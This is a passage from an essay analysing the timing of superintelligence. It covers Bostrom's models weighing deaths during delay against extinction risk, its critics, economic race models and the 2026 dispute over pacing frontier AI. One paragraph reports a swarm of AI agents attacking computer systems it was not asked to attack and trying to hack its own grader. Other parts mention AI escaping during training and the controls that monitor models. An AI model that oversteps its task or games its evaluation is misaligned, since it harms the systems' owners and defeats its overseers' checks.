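Few people who want faster AI have worked out how much danger its benefits would justify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the question in 2003 and again in 2026, and reached nearly opposite answers because he counted different people.

### From all future people to people alive now

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity spreads beyond Earth, far more people could live in the future than have lived so far, and every year of delay means that some of them never exist. Bostrom argued that the size of this possible future is a reason to be careful rather than to hurry. Suppose a good future would last a billion years. Starting it 10 million years late would lose 1% of it. An existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects,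 would lose all of it, so lowering the chance of one by one percentage point is also worth 1% of the future. By this reasoning, a one-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of 10 million years, so a delay of ten or twenty years hardly matters.

The same paper noted that the conclusion changes for someone who cares only about existing people, because those people benefit from a technology only if it arrives before they die. They therefore need speed as well as safety. Bostrom (2026) developed this idea into a series of models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He took a person-affecting view, which counts how well things go for people who exist or will exist anyway, but not whether additional people come to exist. In practice he counted only people alive today.

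Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have risky surgery. He was answering writers who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a healthy person gains nothing by playing. Without surgery the patient will probably die within months, though the risk on any given day is small. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but if it works it brings many more years in better health. A sensible patient might accept a considerable risk or wait for a better surgeon, but could not wait forever.

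In this analogy the disease is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes radically. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on the danger of superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

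### The simple model

People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that after superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year. If that risk never rose, a person would live another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average.

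Now suppose that launching a superintelligence immediately would kill everyone with probability *x*, and otherwise give everyone those 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version uses hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance of dying per year, given survival so far, and if it never changes, the average remaining life is one divided by it. Let *m*₀ be the hazard rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now is then better than never launching if

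(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀

or, rearranged,

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

Bostrom also tries a much smaller benefit, in which superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60. The highest acceptable risk then falls to 33%, or to 67% if life also becomes twice as good. Even 33% is an enormous risk by the standards of drug approval, but a seriously ill patient might reasonably take it.

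The formula compares launching now with never launching. Most people who want to slow AI down don't propose giving it up forever, so they can accept the whole calculation and still want a pause. They are choosing between launching now and launching later, which requires a different model.

### The best time to launch

Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. If safety research cuts this chance by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years it is

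*p*(*t*) = *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

The average remaining life of people alive today, if the launch happens at time *t*, is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1/*m*₁ years that follow.

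To find the best moment, consider someone who is still alive and could wait slightly longer. Per year of waiting, the chance of disaster falls by *rp*, which is worth *rp*/*m*₁ years of life, and the person also gets to live through the wait itself. Against this, there is a chance *m*₀ of dying first and missing a launch worth (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two sides are equal:

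*rp*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁

Multiplying by *m*₁ and solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

The time it takes for the risk to fall that far is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the risk is already below that level, the best time to launch is now.

For example, take Bostrom's hazard rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Then *r* is about 0.105, the risk at which to launch is 0.0243/0.1304 ≈ 18.6%, and the best delay is ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105 ≈ 9.4 years. This matches the figure in Bostrom's own table of delays. (The table has one misprint, which a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

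Putting other dates into the formula for *E*(*t*) shows how much the timing matters:

| Launch | People alive today who survive until then | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 50% | 700 years |
| In 5 years | 88% | 30% | 875 years |
| In 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 years |
| In 20 years | 61% | 6% | 813 years |
| In 30 years | 47% | 2% | 668 years |
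| Never | – | – | 40 years |

So anyone who accepts these inputs should want a delay of about nine years, purely to save the lives of people alive today. The best delay is shorter if safety research goes much faster, because the risk soon becomes small, and it is also shorter if research goes much slower. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best under the formula, because more people would die during a delay than the added safety would save.

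Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people die during a short delay, so on his own terms the case for waiting is stronger than his table indicates. A constant hazard rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifetime but implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. At the real death rate of about 0.75% a year, the same formula gives a best delay of 20 years instead of 9.4. The rate would rise to perhaps 1% as today's population aged, which would reduce the best delay to about 17 years.

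### Discounting, caution and the worse off

Bostrom also varies how much the extra years are worth. The table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50%. The last column, which follows from the same formulas, gives the highest risk worth taking if safety never improves.

| Assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Highest risk worth taking if it never falls |
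|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 97% |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 44% |
| As above, and life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 72% |
| As above, and added years are worth less the more one has | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 61% |

Discounting makes the largest difference. If each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before it, the 1,400 years with superintelligence are worth about as much as 33 years now, and the 40 years without it are worth about 18. Superintelligence then offers less than twice as much as people already have, instead of 35 times as much. The 97% figure therefore depends on giving full weight to years that people might live many centuries from now. Many philosophers think it irrational to care less about a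 year just because it is later, but most people seem to do so when they make choices.

The last row assumes people are cautious, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it. Bostrom assumes that the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. This is only mild caution, because someone with these preferences would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling the rest of their (discounted) life. A more cautious person would want to wait longer.

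Bostrom then asks whose interests should count most. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and the old and the sick may not live to see a late launch. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off would therefore mean launching earlier.

Bostrom considers the opposing idea that a life is more or less complete at seventy and later years add little. This would favour much longer delays, because the young would have the most to lose. He thinks the idea seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in return for excellent health.

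That is a good answer to the idea that a life is complete at seventy, but it doesn't settle who is worst off. Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence. If a launch goes wrong, a child who dies at six has a shorter life than any of the old people waiting for a cure. Someone who prioritises whoever ends up worst off should give that outcome more weight, and so favour more caution.

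### Moving fast, then pausing

Since nobody can launch a superintelligence today, Bostrom uses a more realistic model that separates the time it takes to develop the system from any pause between completing it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use its abilities in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

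If the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause before release is 1.3 years. If people could skip the five years of development, they should, and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The pause lasts 1.3 years because the model assumes that safety progress drops from 25% a year to 5% at exactly that point. Many of Bostrom's other results also fall at points where the assumed rate changes. The model supports the general idea that a pause does the most good when safety research is most productive, but it can't show when that will be.

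The advice also assumes that a finished system is harmless until somebody releases it. If the system could escape or cause harm during training and testing, developers who rushed to build it would take much of the risk before the pause began. They would also have given up the safety research they could have done on weaker systems.

In another version of the calculation, Bostrom adds safety tests, so that developers release a system sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and adds a year and a half to the average wait. The tests are useful only if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed them.

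### Whether future people count

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive today. Häggström recalls that in 2013 Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. The restriction is in the paper's title, so Häggström does not accuse Bostrom of hiding it, but he worries that readers will remember the case for speed and that Bostrom can point to the restriction whenever someone objects. A 2026 Marginal Revolution post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, gives this worry some support. It reprints the abstract, which mentions a "person-affecting stance" but does not explain that this leaves out future generations.

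Bostrom replied to similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered, but he thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth and so is worth studying separately. This is a normal way to do philosophy, but it means the paper does not give his considered verdict on when to build superintelligence.

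Another reader tested how much the results depend on ignoring future people. If the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay for people alive today is about eight months, which gives them 1,120 years of life on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait about 11 years. They would still expect around 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. So there is no case for hurrying if people care even moderately about what happens after them.

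Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether people care if humanity continues after them. Some pointed to falling birth rates and to how little politicians talk about the distant future. Others answered that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. Both sides have a point, but having few children is weak evidence that someone would not mind if humanity ended. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents. This works for relatives who are already alive but, as Häggström notes, leaves out any concern for people who are not yet born.

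Another objection is that the same reasoning would have applied to every earlier generation. If medieval people had been offered a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 96% chance of extinction, the simple model would have favoured accepting, and probably nobody alive today would exist. A defender of the person-affecting view can consistently accept this, because people who never exist do not miss anything, but most others will take it as a reason to doubt the view.

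### Killing most people to extend the lives of a few

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that his probability of doom can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. One reader pointed out that, under the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous. The reader added that the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the second leaves survivors who can have descendants.

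Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that his later models include more factors. He also said that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery that kills a known share of people would also leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which some people think is bad in itself.

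These replies are fair, and they show that the two gambles are morally different. But anyone who gives them also accepts the main point, that a rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch. The later models don't fully remove the difficulty either, because in the worked example, launching at the best moment still has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

### Consent

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He expects, though he cites no survey, that most ordinary people would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

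Bostrom replied in the online discussion that the patient in the analogy decides whether to have the surgery, and that working out the risks helps the patient decide. Although an analysis of what is good for people can be used in place of a vote, it can also help them decide how to vote.

This defends the calculation but not the analogy to surgery. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Healthy young people would have to take the same risk as people who are dying. Häggström's proposal does not fully solve this problem, because a majority could still impose the gamble on billions who voted against it.

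Supporters of speed can add that people who die during a delay never agreed to wait. If failing to save someone is as bad as killing them, neither choice has everyone's consent, and a vote may be the best available way to decide. If killing is worse, launching requires much stronger permission than waiting. In either case, it would be strange for a handful of company executives to decide for everyone.

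### Whether superintelligence would deliver the extra years

All of Bostrom's large numbers depend on superintelligence leading to rejuvenation that reaches nearly everyone. He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because clinical trials and distribution would still take time. Trials and distribution might also take time after superintelligence is launched, though it could perhaps predict the results of many trials.

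A long wait for the treatments makes little difference. If rejuvenation arrived 20 years after a successful launch, the limit in the simple model would fall from 97% to 95%, and the best delay in the worked example would rise by about two months. Doubt about whether rejuvenation will ever arrive matters somewhat more. If a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of leading to it and otherwise changed nothing, the limit would be 77% and the best delay 11.5 years. The potential extra life is so long that even a small chance of it largely determines the result.

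Unequal access can completely change how much risk is worth taking. One reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the extra centuries. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, which justifies almost no risk. Access would probably be much wider, because cheap medicines eventually spread. But if half the world never got the treatment, those people would face the same risk as everyone else and gain nothing, even though average life expectancy would still rise enormously.

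Another reader objected that some outcomes are worse than death. A few people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's formulas assign every year of life a positive value, so they leave this out. A miserable life of 1,400 years would count against a launch as heavily as a happy one of the same length counts in its favour, so the possibility matters even if it is unlikely.

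People may also be able to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing developed without it would justify a much longer delay, because fewer people would die while they waited. In one of his scenarios with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if deaths fall to the level he expects after superintelligence. Readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is. He answered that progress on ageing has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he takes as a reason to pause late rather than early. That possibility is equally a reason to use existing AI for research on ageing, since success would make waiting much less deadly.

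### Bostrom's own limits on what follows

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In his models, a single person can choose the launch date. Real governments and companies can only try to influence it, and a badly designed pause might do more harm than good.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones. Development could move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance more abruptly afterward. And a temporary pause might become permanent, partly because the people in charge are seldom very old or ill and would always have a personal reason to wait a little longer.

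Some readers replied that most of these describe a failed pause, and that a well-enforced one would avoid them. That is true, but a government has to judge a pause by how it is likely to turn out. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use its lead for extra safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He admits that leads are now only a few months, which leaves little time for even the brief pauses that come out best in his models.

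### How economists have treated the same trade-off

The economist Charles Jones has studied a similar choice, in which the benefit of AI is mainly wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at about six times what they spend in it. Using AI for a year then raises spending by 10%, while the risk of extinction is equivalent to a 6% loss of spending, so the gamble is worth taking at first.

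As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. AI is worth using until people value a year of life at ten times their annual spending, when the gain and loss from using it are equal. A small change in the assumption about how quickly extra money loses value makes a large difference to when they reach that point and how much risk they accept. If it loses value fairly slowly (logarithmic utility), they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If it loses value faster, so that the benefit of an extra dollar falls with the square of income, they should stop after about four and a half years and a total risk of 4%.

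Jones's earlier work on economic growth rests on the same reasoning. Richer societies spend more of their income on health, and it can be best for them to slow growth or redirect research towards safety. But as Bostrom notes, the tolerable risk in Jones's economic model of AI rises greatly if AI also reduces ordinary deaths. Extra money matters less to people as they get richer, but an extra healthy year remains valuable, so saving lives is a much better reason than prosperity to accept danger.

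Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tries to explain what makes safety improve, which Jones and Bostrom do not. It considers a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In this setup, having a powerful model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each advance. Slowing down without doing more safety research therefore increases the total risk, because the same advances still happen and people spend more months exposed to the existing models.

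Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1% and to delay progress by no more than a year. In the numerical scenario, the risk from the most advanced model would be 57 times the limit without protection. Safety research has to halve that risk almost six times, and each halving takes about three months with all the company's computing power. The company has 30 months (18 at full speed and 12 of delay), so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan's central estimate.

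The best plan Gan describes is to do only safety research at first and then repeat the original development path. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the company can follow that path with a smaller share of its computing power and use the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to fulfill both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

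These figures are the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so they are illustrations rather than measurements. Taken at face value, they imply that a one-year delay would save far more lives than it would lose, which makes it easily worthwhile by Bostrom's standard. The delay would result in 62 million deaths if superintelligence would have prevented every death. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of control over AI, which might not kill everyone. But even if only one in ten such catastrophes did, lowering the chance from 75% to 8% would save an expected 550 million people. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to argue that the risk is far lower than 75%, or that safety research would reduce it by far less.

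Gan also nearly reverses Bostrom's order, putting safety research first and rapid development second. The orders differ because only the launch is risky in Bostrom's models, so researchers can safely study a system before releasing it. In Gan's model each advance is dangerous, and a pause at the end cannot undo the risk already taken. Gan still allows for Bostrom's point that research may become more productive later, which favours delaying some of it.

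Competition creates a separate problem. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that each improve their technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is better. Developing the technology, rather than using it, risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and this risk grows as the leader goes further.

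If each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, both eventually stop. The firm that stops first knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops alone loses business while the rival carries on and the danger continues. Both firms can then rationally keep racing until disaster is certain.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. When each firm thinks it quite likely that its rival would never stop, every stable outcome in the model ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop. At intermediate levels, better monitoring can make things worse at first, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision is tempted to wait for the rival to stop.

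The firms in this model care only about profit, so the model can't show how long a delay would be best for anyone else. But it is relevant to Bostrom's advice to move fast and pause at the end. By the time a company has a system worth pausing over, it may have a competitor close behind, no reliable way to see what that competitor is doing, and little reason to trust it. The companies are much more likely to pause at that stage if they have already agreed how to check on each other.

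## The 2026 dispute over slowing the most advanced AI

In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began asking for ways to slow down together. More than a thousand employees signed a statement in July, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called outright for pacing. Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases within ten years, so the best-known supporter of slower AI already accepts much of what opponents could argue about the lives at stake.

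Until then, people had mainly used the promise of cures to argue for speed. *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), an April podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, describes it as one of the most common arguments from executives racing to build superintelligence. If the promise is true, anyone who wants to slow down is "essentially letting people die". The guest, Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, thinks it is false. *Must AI cure cancer?*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, takes the hope seriously but also notes that enthusiasts use it to justify "nearly any and all downsides".

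### Strict tests for models, faster approval for drugs

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating frontier models and the products people make with them in opposite ways. Frontier models would face rules like those for aircraft. A qualified outside body would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

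Downstream applications (products or discoveries made with AI) would get lighter treatment. Amodei worries more about regulators holding these back than about them missing dangers. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the FDA or its European counterpart, and he expects AI to lead to far more candidates. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and dose-finding trials. He would also like new surrogate measures, especially for ageing and brain diseases, and "synthetic control arms", which compare treated patients with existing data so that a trial needs fewer volunteers.

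The division makes sense because a regulator can withdraw a bad drug, but a dangerous model could do enormous damage before anyone could shut it down, even to people who never used it.

Faster approval might also save more time than pacing loses. If reforms cut two years from an eight-year approval process, and slower models delay a drug's discovery by one year, patients still get the drug a year sooner than under today's rules. Supporters of speed can fairly answer that they want both the reforms and the faster models, which would get patients the drug two years sooner. The reforms would save lives with or without pacing, so they don't cancel out the deaths that pacing causes.

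Some of the reforms also carry risks seen in the history of drug approval. A comparison with old records might have missed the deaths that the randomised CAST trial revealed. Surrogates for brain diseases have a mixed record too. The FDA gave early approval to two Alzheimer's drugs because they cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. A large trial showed that one of them, lecanemab, slows patients' decline. The maker of the other, aducanumab, dropped it in 2024 without finishing the trial meant to confirm a benefit. Amodei acknowledges the danger of "snake-oil drugs", and his proposal to set the standards before the methods are ready would at least give regulators time to check simulations against real trials.

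### The employees' statement

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior researchers at Google. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

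The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The statement refers to a "dramatically better future" but not to medicine. The signatories had no need to weigh cures against the proposal, because developing the tools doesn't delay anything until somebody uses them.

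Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* separates three claims in the statement: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. It warns that actually slowing down should not be taken lightly, because advances in AI could lead to "new cures for diseases".

The same month, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, proposed a much longer delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the proposal's six authors, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. If superintelligence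 would otherwise arrive around 2030, the proposal would delay it by ten years, and the number of people who might die waiting becomes a serious objection.

### Why Amodei wants pacing despite the cures

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) begins with the benefits of AI. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

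Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the speed of AI development. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

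Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal to pause AI made little sense because there was nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and researchers can learn from them how to build safer ones. He believes that slowing down to gain a year or two for this work could greatly reduce the risk.

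Amodei can expect AI to produce cures and still want to slow the most advanced AI, because slowing it would delay the cures somewhat, whereas a catastrophe could end the work on them or kill the patients waiting for them. The argument depends, as Gan's model does, on safety researchers using the extra time well. Amodei has given a reason to expect that they will, though no estimate of how much they would achieve in a year could be very reliable.

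Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, and Amodei expects progress "will still seem fast".

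### Replies from Amodei's opponents

David Sacks, a technology investor who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered the same weekend. In a post quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), he told the companies that if they wanted to slow down they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel. He also thought they had ordinary business reasons for caution, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and because customers prefer predictable models.

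The Free Beacon's editors agreed, and added that pacing AI worldwide would mean giving up America's lead over China. Neither the editorial nor the part of Sacks's post that it quotes mentions patients or cures. Opposition also came from outside politics, for example in Kumar's (2026) essay for Time, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*.

Thayer was the opponent who focused on saving lives, and wanted companies to use AI to research cancer instead of slowing its development. These goals are less opposed than the title suggests. If companies moved computing power from improving AI to researching cancer, frontier models would improve more slowly, which is roughly what Amodei wants.

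The commercial argument and the argument about China are both hard to combine with an appeal to saving lives. If Sacks is right that customers and courts will make companies trade some power for reliability anyway, then much of the delay will happen without any agreement or law, and opponents cannot blame an agreement or law for the deaths from that part of the delay. If China would carry on at full speed while America slowed down, Chinese companies would presumably make the medical discoveries, and patients would wait only until those companies caught up. An opponent can still say that America would lose its lead if China didn't slow down too, or that patients would lose their cures if it did, but both losses are unlikely to happen in full.

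Sacks has a good point about motives, since a company that is ahead may benefit if everyone agrees to slow down. That is a reason for outsiders to check any agreement. But telling companies to stop on their own ignores the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm that stops alone loses business while the danger continues. Liability is also an incomplete answer because it gives a company little reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for, and Amodei worries about disasters that large.

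### The White House accord and the November sequel

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use;
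- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Amodei also signed, but told reporters it was only "a start".

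None of the four layers limits how fast models improve, so people who oppose pacing because they believe faster AI would save lives have little reason to object to them. An audit could lead a company to hold back a model with a serious fault, but the company would make that choice itself. The accord left much of Amodei's plan undone. The accord's use of outside evaluators resembles his first step, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is part of his second. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had ruled out the kind of cooperation the third step requires, although the White House had agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

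In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) called for a law requiring companies to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace the frontier more generally. Because it would be binding, it would be much more likely than the accord to delay medical progress.

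The sequel makes Amodei's medical motives clearer. He started out as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected his family, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up that work. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of these benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He therefore shares some of his opponents' reasons for rejecting a halt, but disagrees with them about a slowdown.

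He also objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds of disaster, since the odds depend on how carefully people build it. Bostrom's model makes the same assumption once it includes safety research, which is why waiting can be worthwhile in that model even for people who count only lives. The AI Futures Project shares this reasoning but would wait until 2040, while Amodei speaks of gaining a year or two.

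### A cancer researcher who hopes for slower AI

In June, Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained why she doesn't want AI to move faster in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She is a counterexample to a common assumption among people who appeal to saving lives. They often speak on behalf of the sick and usually assume that the sick want faster AI.

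At 20, Pierson learned that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Around that time she met Amodei, who was then researching early cancer detection and became her mentor. She is now 35, and surgeons recently removed her ovaries. One in four carriers of her mutation will have had breast cancer by 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Few people would gain more from a cure in the next few years, but Pierson hoped that OpenAI's next big model would be a disappointment.

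Part of her explanation is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI does best where it can generate unlimited data, experiment freely and see exactly what happened, as it can in chess. Mathematics and programming share many of these features. Cancer data come from laboratory experiments and clinical trials, which take time. Doctors cannot experiment freely on patients, and the data give only an imperfect picture of what is going wrong in the body.

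She also thinks researchers have yet to make full use of the AI they already have, such as AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But her main worry is what else powerful AI would do. She would welcome it if curing cancer were its only effect. AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), a summary of the essay, lists work, inequality, surveillance and war among the problems that would make her accept a longer wait for a cure.

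One person's preference cannot show what patients in general want. Pierson has a high risk of cancer, not a terminal diagnosis, and surgery has already removed part of that risk. A patient with a year to live, like the one who objected to the FDA's treatment of "my certain death", may reasonably choose differently. Personal loss also leads people to different views. Javorsky lost her father to cancer more than a decade ago. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *F Cancer* that the disease killed his mother and several friends, and he agrees with much of Javorsky's criticism. Amodei's losses made him want cures urgently, but he also supports pacing.

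Pierson's arguments matter more than her example. Slowing better models would lead to few deaths from cancer if those models would do little for the disease in the next few years, and her own choice would then be less of a sacrifice than the essay's title suggests. The choice is much harder if they would do a lot, so the evidence on how fast medicine can use better AI is important.

### How far AI-designed drugs have got

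The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease that usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine's software helped find both the protein the drug targets and the drug molecule itself. In a trial of 71 patients, 18 took 60 milligrams once a day, and after 12 weeks they could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start. The 17 patients on placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from ChatGPT, calls the result "promising, not definitive". The groups were small, and lung capacity is only an indirect measure of whether patients will live longer.

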